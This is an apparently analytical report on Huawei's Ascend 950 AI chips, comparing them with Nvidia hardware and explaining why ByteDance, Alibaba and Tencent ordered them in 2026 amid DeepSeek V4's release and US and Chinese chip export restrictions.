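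Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 of the older 910C chips. According to SemiAnalysis, each 910C has about a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell chip (the generation that includes the B300), but the system has more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's 72-chip rack. The system can do almost twice as much 16-bit arithmetic as the rack, with 2.1 times the memory bandwidth and over 3.6 times the memory. It also draws about four times as much power, so Nvidia's rack does roughly twice as much arithmetic per watt.

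In the newer generation, a cabinet of 64 Ascend 950DT chips draws about 100 kilowatts, according to Huawei's product page. A rack of 72 Nvidia B300s draws roughly 140 kilowatts. The table shows each system's rated performance divided by its power.

| Per kilowatt | Huawei cabinet, 64 × 950DT | Nvidia rack, 72 × B300 | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 arithmetic | 1.1 petaflops | 6.9 petaflops | 6 times |
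| FP8 arithmetic | 0.6 petaflops | 2.3 petaflops | 4 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.6 TB/s | 4.1 TB/s | 1.6 times |

The Ascend 950PR comes closest to Nvidia's chips in memory bandwidth, which matters most when a model is generating answers. Adding more Huawei chips is therefore a fairly reasonable way to serve a chatbot, but it is expensive if the goal is raw computing power.

The 8,192-chip supernode that Xu announced uses 950DTs. At 100 kilowatts per cabinet, its 128 compute cabinets would draw nearly 13 megawatts, excluding the 32 cabinets of networking equipment. Xu said it would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's forthcoming NVL144 rack, but that compares 160 cabinets with one. In *Huawei 950 SuperCluster isn't so super*, Peddie compares the systems by floor space and writes that Huawei's 160 cabinets provide 16 exaflops (16,000 petaflops) in FP4, while five of Nvidia's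 provide 18. Huawei's current product page lists a maximum of 1,024 chips, an eighth of what Xu announced.

All of this concerns the 950DT. Huawei also planned supernode servers with the 950PR, but joining more chips doesn't change the ratio of computing power to memory bandwidth. A buyer would need 160 of the 950PRs to match the total memory bandwidth of 64 of the 950DTs.

### Moving a model from CUDA

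Wccftech reported that one of the attractions of the 950PR was CANN Next, a new version of Huawei's software that resembles Nvidia's CUDA more closely. Engineers can keep more of their habits and code structure when they write the Ascend version of a program, but programs compiled for Nvidia chips will not run on Ascend.

Engineers moving a model to Ascend rarely have to rewrite it, because most model code calls a general framework such as PyTorch, and widely used serving programs, including SGLang and vLLM, already support Ascend. The hard part is the kernels, small programs that each carry out a single operation, such as multiplying two matrices, and are written to run as fast as possible on a particular chip. AI companies write their most important kernels by hand.

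In CUDA, a programmer writes instructions for one thread, and the chip runs thousands of copies of it on different pieces of data. On earlier Ascend chips, the programmer had to arrange the data into large regular blocks and pass them through the chip in sequence. The 950 series supports both styles. It can also fetch memory in pieces of 128 bytes, down from 512, which wastes less bandwidth when the data a program needs is scattered. A CUDA kernel ported to the 950 series can therefore keep its basic logic, but engineers still have to rewrite the parts that depend on the layout of the chip's cores and caches, and then tune them again for speed.

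The 950PR's new number formats also save work, because the chip can run FP8 models without converting them. SGLang's instructions for running DeepSeek V4 Flash on machines of the 910C generation use a version of the model converted to INT8, and a team that does this has to check that the conversion has not made the answers worse.

DeepSeek's work shows how much still has to be done by hand. On 30 September 2026 it released Ascend support for six software tools, five of them its own. The tools cover matrix multiplication, attention (the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones), communication between experts and other tasks. DeepSeek published separate Ascend projects for matrix multiplication and expert communication. The one tool from outside DeepSeek, TileLang, is an open-source language for writing kernels at a higher level, leaving more of the chip-specific detail to a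 compiler. The attention kernel reached 98.5% of the hardware's peak, according to 中财网's *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), a summary of a brokerage note.

Even code written for older Ascend chips does not always work on newer ones. Huawei's documentation for CANN 9.0 describes a library function that works on the two previous generations but not on the Atlas 350.

Experts disagree about how good Huawei's software is. Shan and Patel call the ecosystem mature and well developed, while Epoch AI still puts CANN years behind CUDA. They may disagree partly because they have different companies' models in mind. DeepSeek has written and published code for running its own designs on Ascend, so the three firms can serve DeepSeek's models there without much trouble. For Doubao, Qwen or Tencent's models, they can reuse that code only where the designs are similar, and have to write the rest themselves.

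### Measured performance

Huawei's engineers published results for DeepSeek-R1 on the CloudMatrix 384 in 2025. Each 910C chip processed 6,688 prompt tokens a second and generated 1,943 tokens a second, with each user waiting less than 50 milliseconds per token. When the engineers cut the permitted wait to 15 milliseconds, output fell to 538 tokens a second. Each chip could therefore handle nearly 100 simultaneous conversations at the 50-millisecond limit but only about eight at 15 milliseconds, so serving the same number of users at the faster speed would take about 12 times as many chips.

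Huawei's engineers also reported that the 910C produced more tokens per unit of rated arithmetic than published results for Nvidia's H100 and H800 (a version of the H100 for China). For reading prompts, that's a reasonable measure of how well the software uses the chip. For writing answers, the measure favors Huawei, because the 910C has about as much memory bandwidth as an H100 but only three quarters of the rated arithmetic, so its output is divided by a smaller number.

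Shan and Patel tested a real 950PR, timing how long its cores took to fetch data from memory. The time rose gradually from 134 nanoseconds to 182 as they gave the chip up to 56 blocks of work, then jumped to 391 nanoseconds at 64. This fits a chip with 56 cores for general calculations, where any further blocks have to wait for a second round. Tests like these confirm the chip's design, but they don't show how many users it could serve.

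The most informative results come from DeepSeek, which on 1 December 2026 released DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) describes the accompanying figures as a two-hour snapshot of the live service. Half of all requests got their first token within 277 milliseconds, and each user then received about 138 tokens a second. The hardware was a supernode of 950DTs, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026). The short wait depends heavily on stored prompts, since only 26,030 of the almost 930,000 tokens each chip took in per second were new.

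That lower number is more useful for judging the 950PR, which has the same logic dies. V4.1 Flash uses 8 billion parameters for each input token and 16 billion for each output token, according to DeepSeek (2026). Processing 26,030 input tokens a second therefore takes at least 0.42 petaflops, or 40% to 50% of a 950DT's rated FP8 speed, depending on the grade. The 950PR could probably process prompts nearly as fast, but it would generate answers much more slowly because it has 40% of the 950DT's bandwidth.

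DeepSeek also compared the 950DT with an Nvidia Blackwell chip:

| Measure | 950DT as a share of the Blackwell chip |
|---|---|
| Speed for one user, lightly loaded | 94% |
| Answer-writing throughput | 42% |
| Prompt-reading throughput | 33% |
| Revenue per chip per hour | 37% |

The first three figures come from 中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026). The last comes from the hourly revenues in 中财网's *国模国芯加速协同 昇腾950DT承接DeepSeek大模型推理* (2026), which are 117.9 yuan for the 950DT and 318.1 yuan for the other platform. The second article mistakenly describes the lower figure as a cost advantage, when it is what the operator earns.

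How far the 950DT trails Nvidia's system depends mostly on load. The gap was 7% with eight users and 64% with 256, according to 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*. With few users, both systems spend much of their time on fixed delays, such as passing data between chips, which a faster chip doesn't shorten much. With many users, Nvidia's extra computing power and bandwidth matter more. Operators make their money at high load, so the 256-user result is a better guide to the 950DT's value than the eight-user result.

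Still, 37% is about twice what the specifications suggest, as 钛媒体 put the chip's computing power at 17.9% of its rival's. Better software could explain the difference, or it could be that generating answers depends on bandwidth, where the 950DT is less far behind. DeepSeek ran both tests and depends on Huawei for chips, so the result could somewhat favour Ascend. The code is public and also runs on Blackwell, so anyone with the hardware can now check the result.

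If the Blackwell chip costs as much as a B300, a 950DT costs 40% to 50% as much and generates 37% as much revenue, so Nvidia's chip would be a somewhat better buy. For a company that can't get enough chips of any kind, a 950DT still looks very profitable. If demand kept it busy enough to bring in 117.9 yuan an hour, revenue would cover a $16,000 price in under six weeks, before counting the server, staff or power. Electricity for a 950DT's share of a cabinet would cost only about 1.6 yuan an hour, at one yuan per kilowatt-hour.

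There is much less evidence about training. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on older Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei has since published training speeds for its 8,192-chip supernode, but these were projections, because Xu announced them a year before the machine was due. Huawei intends the 950DT for training, and the 950PR that the three firms ordered in the spring is mainly for running trained models.

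## Why did firms that had passed over earlier Ascend chips order this one?

The three firms ordered the 950PR mainly because they needed far more inference capacity and could no longer count on Nvidia to supply it. Moving their software to the 950PR also took less work than moving it to the 910C. DeepSeek's V4 model, which press reports often credit with the orders, came out three weeks after The Information reported them. The firms were expecting V4, which probably made their orders larger, and they asked Huawei for more chips once it was out.

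### The 910B: ordered but not delivered

ByteDance had already tried to buy Ascend chips in bulk. In 2024 it ordered more than 100,000 of the Ascend 910B, the 910C's predecessor, but by July it had received fewer than 30,000, according to Reuters' *ByteDance plans new AI model trained with Huawei chips, sources say*. That was about half of what it would have received by then if deliveries had been spread evenly over the year. The order still made ByteDance one of Huawei's largest AI customers, while it was also the biggest buyer of Nvidia's H20.

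ByteDance used the 910B mostly for inference. Three people told Reuters that it also planned to train a model on the chip, though a less powerful one than Doubao. Two of them said ByteDance could not set a date for the training because its chips were too few and too weak. A spokesman replied that ByteDance was not developing any new model.

The 910C seemed likely to sell better than earlier Ascend chips. ByteDance, Baidu and the state-owned operator China Mobile tested it in 2024, and early talks pointed to orders of more than 70,000 chips, worth about $2 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei already has a new chip to rival Nvidia's AI GPUs*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. But in June 2025 Liu reported in *Nvidia's Biggest Chinese Rival Huawei Struggles to Win at Home* that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were still only testing Huawei's chips. Employees told Liu that the firms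 preferred to stay with Nvidia, even though US export rules had made its chips scarce.

### Why the three firms turned down the 910C

Software was one obstacle because the firms had built their systems on Nvidia's CUDA, and Huawei's CANN had fewer features. According to *China's Tech Titans Aren't Buying Huawei Chips Due To Overheating Issues*, Saleem's summary of Liu's reporting, many of them expected Huawei to adapt to their platforms.

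Another problem was **overheating**, which ByteDance and Alibaba both ran into when they tested the 910C, according to AAStocks' *Technical Issues & US Sanctions Dampen Huawei Ascend AI Chip's Appeal* (2025). Even an occasional fault like that is expensive in a large training job.

**Stocks of Nvidia chips** allowed the firms to wait. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts in mid-2025 that the company had enough high-end chips to train "a few more generations" of models. But he said Tencent could "potentially make use of other chips" for its growing inference needs, according to *Chinese tech groups prepare for AI future without Nvidia*. Tencent ordered the 950PR almost a year later.

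**US penalties** worried firms with business abroad. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that companies using Huawei's advanced AI chips could be breaking export controls. AAStocks reported that at least one Chinese data centre company cancelled a tentative order as a result. State-owned companies and local governments had less overseas business at risk, and they became the 910C's main customers.

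Saleem also mentions that the internet firms were reluctant to depend on a competitor. Huawei could improve its software and cooling, and the stocks of Nvidia chips would run down in time, but a better chip would not remove the rivalry or the legal risk. If those had been the main obstacles, the firms would probably have turned down the 950PR too.

### What the 950PR tests changed

Customers who tried samples of the 950PR in early 2026 were much happier with it. Reuters' sources said this was because it was more compatible with CUDA than the 910C and responded faster. They gave no measurements and did not say which models the firms had run.

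The comment about response speeds is surprising, because the 950PR has only half the 910C's memory bandwidth and should generate answers more slowly. The sources may have meant the wait before an answer begins, where the 950PR's FP8 support gives it an advantage. Better software could also have helped.

Raw computing power was not the attraction. The same sources called the 950PR only a small improvement on the 910C in that respect.

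Huawei had meanwhile made its software easier to work with. It opened CANN's source code to outside developers in August 2025, according to Caixin (2025), so customers' engineers could look into problems themselves instead of waiting for Huawei.

Price may also have mattered, though none of the sources mention it as a reason. Talks in 2024 implied a price of about $28,600 for each 910C, and a 950PR cost a quarter to a third of that in March 2026. The older figure may include servers, which would narrow the gap. Still, a cheap chip that only does inference is a smaller risk than an expensive one meant to replace Nvidia's chips for everything.

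### The growth of inference

Demand for inference was growing very fast. The table shows how many tokens ByteDance's Doubao models processed each day. The figures come from Volcano Engine, as reported in 李's *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro* (2026), KrASIA's *Doubao usage surges past 30 trillion tokens* (2025) and TechNode (2026).

| Month | Tokens a day |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 0.12 trillion |
| March 2025 | 12.7 trillion |
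| September 2025 | More than 30 trillion |
| March 2026 | More than 120 trillion |
| June 2026 | More than 180 trillion |

Tan Dai of Volcano Engine attributed the growth in early 2026 mainly to AI video and to agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps and call the model at each one. Reuters also pointed to agents, particularly the rapid spread of OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

In June, Tan said there was no sign of a slowdown, according to 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026). Growth was steady in absolute terms, as Doubao added about 60 trillion daily tokens in each of the first two quarters of 2026, but quarterly percentage growth fell from 100% to 50%.

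Most of this traffic seems to come from ByteDance's own products. 证券时报 put China's public-cloud total for 2025 at 1,944 trillion tokens, of which Volcano Engine handled 49.5%. Volcano Engine's share works out to about 2.6 trillion tokens a day, but the Doubao models were already processing 12.7 trillion a day by March of that year. The public-cloud total appears to leave out ByteDance's own apps. If it does, ByteDance was paying for most of the growth itself and had good reason to look for cheaper chips.

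National totals are less useful. TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026) gives the March figure, and its *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) gives the June figure. Together, they would mean that Doubao's share of the country's tokens fell from 86% to 36% in three months, but it is much more likely that the two totals count different things.

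Token counts are hard to convert into chip counts. At the rates DeepSeek published for its V4.1 Flash model, about 750 Ascend 950DTs could take in 60 trillion tokens a day if nearly all of the prompt text were already stored from earlier requests, as it is at DeepSeek. If none of it were stored, the work would take about 27,000 chips. Generating the answers would take more chips, as would larger models, video and peak hours. The growth in token use explains why ByteDance wanted more inference chips, but it is consistent with either a modest order or a very large one.

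Growth was only part of the reason for the change. Doubao's traffic more than doubled between March and September 2025, yet ByteDance bought almost no Ascend chips that year. The halt in H20 supplies in April 2025 had also exposed a shortage of computing capacity, according to TechNode's December 2025 report on ByteDance's 40 billion yuan budget. The stockpiles that had let the firms wait were no longer enough, and a more usable Huawei chip was on its way.

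### DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so any cloud company can run them and sell access. When DeepSeek releases a popular model, companies like Alibaba and Tencent need chips to serve it, even though they have models of their own.

AI developers normally show a major new model to the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD before release so that the two companies can tune their software for it. With V4, DeepSeek gave Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a head start of several weeks and gave Nvidia and AMD no early access, two people told Reuters in February 2026 (*DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*, republished by The Standard).

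DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes two versions:

- V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token.
- V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion.

Both models can handle a million tokens of text at once. At that length, V4-Pro's stored record of the conversation takes up 10% as much memory as the earlier V3.2's. V4-Pro's expert weights also use the compact FP4 format. Both savings help on Nvidia's chips too, but they are especially useful on a chip with slow memory like the 950PR. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) describe the model as designed partly with inference on Ascend in mind.

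Some reports claimed more than DeepSeek's own documents support. Capacity's *DeepSeek V4 triggers scramble for Huawei AI chips* (2026) said that DeepSeek had optimised V4 for Huawei's processors "rather than Nvidia hardware". The technical report describes a method of sending data between chips while they calculate, which made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast. DeepSeek tested it on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, and the code it released with the report was for Nvidia's CUDA platform. The text of DeepSeek's English launch notice (2026) does not mention Ascend.

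Huawei announced on launch day that V4 ran on its older A2 and A3 products as well as the 950, according to CGTN (2026). Several other Chinese chipmakers also had the model working that day. TrendForce called this a first, because support on chips other than Nvidia's had usually come months later. A company that wanted to offer V4 therefore did not strictly need the 950PR or any other Huawei chip.

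Which chips DeepSeek used to train V4 is less clear. Huawei said its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training, while DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia's, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. A senior US official had told Reuters in February that DeepSeek trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips in mainland China. Companies buying the 950PR for inference had little reason to care, since they could download the finished model either way.

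Alibaba Cloud offered both versions of V4 at DeepSeek's own prices on the day of release. Reuters reported that Tencent Cloud launched a preview service the same day on servers in China and Singapore. Neither company said which chips it was using. Huawei had barely begun mass production of the 950PR, so most of this early service must have run on other hardware.

### DeepSeek's prices

V4-Pro cost up to 12 times as much as V4-Flash at launch. DeepSeek blamed a shortage of high-end computing capacity and said Ascend 950 supernodes could bring the price down later in the year. This strongly suggested to cloud companies planning to sell V4 that they would need the new chips to offer it more cheaply.

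In May, before Huawei was due to ship in volume, DeepSeek made a temporary 75% discount permanent, which kept the highest V4-Pro rate at 6 yuan per million tokens instead of 24. According to Digital Pakistan, DeepSeek did not say whether a better supply of Ascend chips contributed to the cut.

DeepSeek then raised its prices steeply in August. V4-Pro's output now cost 27 yuan per million tokens during working hours, and the rate for stored input rose twelvefold, from 0.025 yuan to 0.3, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026). DeepSeek charged less outside peak hours, as a company short of capacity at busy times would, though it may simply have wanted more revenue. The new chips had not made V4-Pro cheaper by mid-August.

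### Did V4 cause the orders?

The order of events rules out the simplest version of the claim.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | A report says ByteDance plans to spend 40 billion yuan on Ascend chips in 2026 |
| January 2026 | Huawei sends out samples of the 950PR |
| February | Reuters reports that Huawei has early access to V4 |
| 27 March | Reuters reports that ByteDance and Alibaba plan to order the 950PR |
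| 3 April | The Information reports bulk orders by all three firms |
| 24 April | DeepSeek releases V4 |
| 29 April | Reuters reports that all three firms are asking Huawei about new orders |

The firms had already placed orders before V4's release, but they could have done so because they expected it. The Information's five sources said that the firms wanted to sell V4 through their clouds and build it into their own apps, and this explanation deserves a good deal of weight. The delivery schedule doesn't contradict it, because even though chips arriving in the second half of the year would be too late for launch day, the firms would expect to serve V4 for months afterward.

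The evidence that V4 prompted the orders is stronger for some firms than for others. The reasons reported for ByteDance's December budget did not include V4, so ByteDance would quite likely have bought large numbers of Ascend chips without it. Reuters' account in March of why Alibaba wanted the chip did not mention DeepSeek either. V4 may have been decisive for Tencent, since the only report of a Tencent order gives it as the reason.

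V4 could also have persuaded the firms that Ascend chips could run their own models. Ben Bajarin, who runs the research firm Creative Strategies, told Reuters in February that most businesses don't run DeepSeek's models, which serve more as a benchmark. If that's right, the firms would not have needed hundreds of thousands of chips just to sell V4. But they could see that a leading Chinese developer trusted Ascend enough to prepare its main model for it, which made it less risky to move Doubao, Qwen or Tencent's models to the same chips. After the launch, He Hui, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Capacity that V4 showed top Chinese models could now run on Chinese hardware.

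The rush after 24 April is easier to link to the release itself. Reuters' sources said demand for the Ascend 950 had surged since V4 came out. Shares in SMIC, which makes the chips, rose 10% in Hong Kong after the launch. But it is unclear how many of the new enquiries became orders. They probably contributed little to the $12 billion forecast, which the Financial Times published only a week after the launch.

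## Which rules kept the three firms from buying Nvidia chips freely?

The US government controlled which Nvidia chips could be exported to China, mainly through published rules and licences. The Chinese government also restricted imports, mainly through private instructions that unnamed people later described to reporters. When the three firms ordered Huawei's 950PR in spring 2026, the US was already willing to license Nvidia's H200, a much stronger chip. No H200s had arrived, because the two governments disagreed about where Chinese firms should use them.

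| Date | Government | Measure | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | US | Nvidia needs a licence to sell the H20 in China | Instruction to Nvidia, which disclosed it |
| May 2025 | US | Companies that use Ascend chips risk breaking US export rules | Published guidance |
| July 2025 | US | Officials begin to grant H20 licences | Individual licences |
| August 2025 | China | Firms should halt Nvidia orders | Reported informal guidance |
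| November 2025 | China | State-funded data centres must use domestic AI chips | Reported guidance, unpublished |
| November 2025 | China | ByteDance may not use Nvidia chips in new data centres | Reported instruction to one firm |
| January 2026 | US | Officials consider H200 licences case by case | Published rule, with licence conditions |
| 2026 | China | Officials approve H200 imports case by case | Reported practice |
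| May 2026 | US | Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries need licences too | Published guidance on a 2023 rule |
| November 2026 | US | Suppliers need licences to equip data centres abroad that serve Chinese firms | Published rule |

### The H20 ban and its reversal

The US had barred Nvidia from selling its leading AI chips in China since 2022, and in April 2025 it extended the restrictions to the H20 by requiring a licence. Nvidia's sales to customers billed in China fell to $2.8 billion in the quarter to July, from $3.7 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune (2025).

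The US government reversed course within about three months and began issuing H20 licences in July. In August, the Trump administration announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if the government received 15% of the proceeds. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said later that month that the government had not published a regulation to put the 15% share into effect, Fortune reported. A few Chinese customers had licences by then, but Nvidia had recorded no H20 sales to China for the quarter.

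### Beijing's unpublished limits

The Chinese government began to object to Nvidia's chips just as the US government eased its restrictions. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, publicly summoned Nvidia to explain suspected security flaws in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. In August The Information reported that the regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, among others, to suspend purchases of Nvidia chips on security grounds. The regulator never published that request.

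A company can read a US rule, ask its lawyers what it allows and apply for a licence, but it can do little of this with a private instruction. Officials can tighten or relax such an instruction, or apply it to a single firm, without telling anyone else. Outsiders also have trouble telling whether it is still in force.

In November 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had ordered new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case on projects further along. The three firms presumably pay for most of their own data centres, so the order would have affected them less than state-owned operators.

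Later that month The Information reported that regulators had barred ByteDance specifically from using Nvidia chips in new data centres. If that is accurate, ByteDance could keep running the Nvidia chips it had but needed another supplier for any new data centre in China. The ban is a plausible reason for its plan to spend 40 billion yuan on Ascend chips, which was reported the following month. Yet ByteDance was also budgeting far more for Nvidia chips, so it evidently hoped for exceptions.

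### The H200: licensed in Washington, blocked in Beijing

In December 2025 President Donald Trump cleared the H200 for sale to approved Chinese customers, in return for 25% of every sale. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, including the B300, remained under the ban.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, published the corresponding rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, on 15 January 2026. Under the rule, officials review license applications for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips case by case, instead of presuming that they will refuse them.

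Under the new policy, an exporter must certify that US customers have enough of the chip and that making more for China will not divert foundry capacity from them. Its shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships for use in the US, according to the Federal Register (2026). The chips must also be tested in the US. The buyer must screen its own customers so that no unauthorised user can reach the chips remotely, which is awkward for a cloud company.

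The stalemate arose from a US condition on where the chips could be used. The relaxed policy covered chips for use inside China, but if a Chinese-owned company wanted them for a data centre abroad, US officials would still refuse by default. Beijing wanted roughly the opposite. It steered Nvidia chips towards the firms' overseas operations and tried to keep the mainland market for domestic suppliers. A firm therefore could not easily comply with both its US licence and Beijing's wishes.

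Beijing could also enforce its preference. Every purchase needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told investors that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero.

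No H200s had shipped to China when The Information reported the Ascend orders on 3 April 2026, almost four months after Trump's announcement. By May, the US government had licensed about ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, to buy up to 100,000 H200s each.

Those licences allowed the three firms to buy a combined 300,000 H200s. Measured in H100-equivalents, these would have matched the computing power of 600,000 950PRs, or 80% of the number Huawei planned to ship to all its customers in 2026. The H200's advantage would be larger for generating answers because its memory is faster.

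### How many H200s arrived?

On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce for industry and security, told Congress that there had been "very few" shipments of Nvidia's H200 chips to mainland China and Hong Kong, and called the quantity "trivial". *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) described these as the first deliveries since the US approved the sales. Kessler's account deserves more weight than most of the evidence about these chips, because he gave it on the record and his bureau issues the licences.

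Beijing was starting to make exceptions at about the same time. According to The Information, officials told several firms in July, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted the firms to prioritize Chinese processors for inference. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, repeated these details.

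That division of work suits Huawei, since the 950PR is an inference chip. The reported policy came three months after the Ascend orders, so it can't explain them by itself. But if officials were already giving similar hints in the spring, a firm would have had little reason to wait for H200s to run its chatbot.

In August the Financial Times, citing two people, reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) summarised the report and added that a few other firms could soon get similar shipments. The two deliveries total about 20,000 chips, but neither company has confirmed the numbers. Each delivery was about a tenth of what the US had licensed the firm to buy.

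One of Reuters' sources gave the figure some support in November, saying that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s over the previous few months. The source may have been counting the same two deliveries plus some newer ones. Neither report identifies Alibaba as a recipient. Together, the reports suggest that about 20,000 chips had reached the mainland through approved channels by August and somewhat more by November. Reuters' sources also described small shipments through intermediaries and indirect routes, but gave no numbers.

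The 20,000 chips delivered are too few to contradict Nvidia's financial outlook. In August the company forecast revenue of $108 billion for the quarter to October, plus or minus 2%, and assumed no revenue from data-centre computing in China. An eight-card H200 server cost about 2 million yuan in mainland China in late 2025, or roughly $37,000 a card. At that price, 20,000 cards would be worth about $700 million, well within the forecast's $2 billion margin of error.

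### The chips in Hong Kong

Beijing wanted the firms to keep most of their H200 allowance off the mainland, and regulators told them they could send the chips to Hong Kong. This looks like a way around the stalemate. Hong Kong lies outside the mainland's customs border, so Beijing can treat a chip there as not imported. US export rules count Hong Kong as part of China, so the chip should still meet the licence condition on location.

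By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, two people told Reuters. Even if five firms had received 10,000 chips each by then, the stockpile would still be more than 90% of the H200s sent to China through approved channels. In H100-equivalents, it matches 1.2 million Huawei 950PRs, 1.6 times as many as Huawei planned to ship in the whole year.

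Tom's Hardware judged that Hong Kong, where the chips were, could not supply enough power to run them. At 700 watts each, 600,000 H200s would draw 420 megawatts, not including cooling or other equipment.

It isn't clear who owns the stockpile. In August the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s that it had built largely for Chinese customers. Many of these are probably the same chips that Reuters' sources described in November, so adding the two figures would count them twice. If customers had paid for all 600,000 by October, Nvidia would have earned about $20 billion from China in a quarter for which it had forecast no revenue there. Nvidia or its distributors therefore probably still owned much of the stock.

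Kessler included Hong Kong when he called shipments trivial in July, so if both accounts are right, nearly all of the chips arrived there in less than four months. Washington must have let them through, and Beijing was holding them up. Reuters' sources said in November that Beijing had yet to approve imports in large volumes.

### The US warning about Huawei's chips

Washington also tried to discourage companies from using Huawei's Ascend chips instead. On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department published guidance on advanced Chinese chips. In its press release, the department first said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, but it soon replaced this with a milder warning about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including certain Ascend models.

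The legal argument behind the guidance has several steps:

- The US claims authority over some chips made abroad, if their makers use American technology or equipment.
- A manufacturer needs a US licence to make such chips for Huawei, which is on a US trade blacklist.
- A separate rule forbids anyone to buy, use or service a product if they know that someone broke US export rules in making or supplying it.
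- The department considered it likely that producers of advanced Ascend chips had broken those rules.

By this reasoning, a company that uses an Ascend chip may be breaking US rules, depending on how the chip was produced and what the company knows about it. The original press release omitted these conditions and presented every use as a violation. The softer wording described the guidance more accurately, but using the chips could still break the rules because the prohibition remained in place.

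The guidance named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D but not the 950PR, which Huawei had not yet announced. Its reasoning would seem to apply to the 950PR too, since SMIC makes the 950 series for Huawei, so the chip's absence from the list would be a weak defence for a buyer.

China's commerce ministry responded that anyone who helped carry out the US measures could be breaking Chinese law. An internet company with customers abroad therefore faced some legal risk if it bought Ascend chips, and a different one if it openly refused them because of the US warning. All three firms ordered the 950PR less than a year later, so they had evidently decided to accept the US legal risk.

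### The limits on computing abroad

Chinese firms could also use Nvidia chips abroad, by buying them through foreign subsidiaries or renting them from someone else's data centre. The US government moved against both routes in 2026.

From November 2023, the US required licences for exports of advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company itself was located. Quartz (2026) reported some doubt about whether Chinese AI companies had been able to get high-end chips through operations in countries like Malaysia. On 31 May 2026, the bureau confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the requirement still applied.

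The bureau had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that a company did not export anything when it rented a foreign customer remote access to its computers. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that US controls therefore did not stop data centres from serving customers in countries where nobody could ship the chips.

The bureau changed this with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An interim final rule takes effect before the public has commented on it, and the bureau can revise it afterwards. The official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November and credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which is odd because Commerce has to enforce it. The text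 became public on 16 November, and the rule took effect on 19 November.

Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. Megaspeed is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026).

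Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to a covered company. A company is covered if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. This includes Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and their foreign subsidiaries. Officials will consider applications case by case.

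The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the format it is using:

- An H200 performs about 2,000 trillion FP8 operations a second, so it scores 2,000 × 8 = 16,000. It takes 750 of them to reach the threshold.
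- A B300 performs about 13,500 trillion FP4 operations a second, so it scores 13,500 × 4 = 54,000. About 220 are enough, or roughly three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

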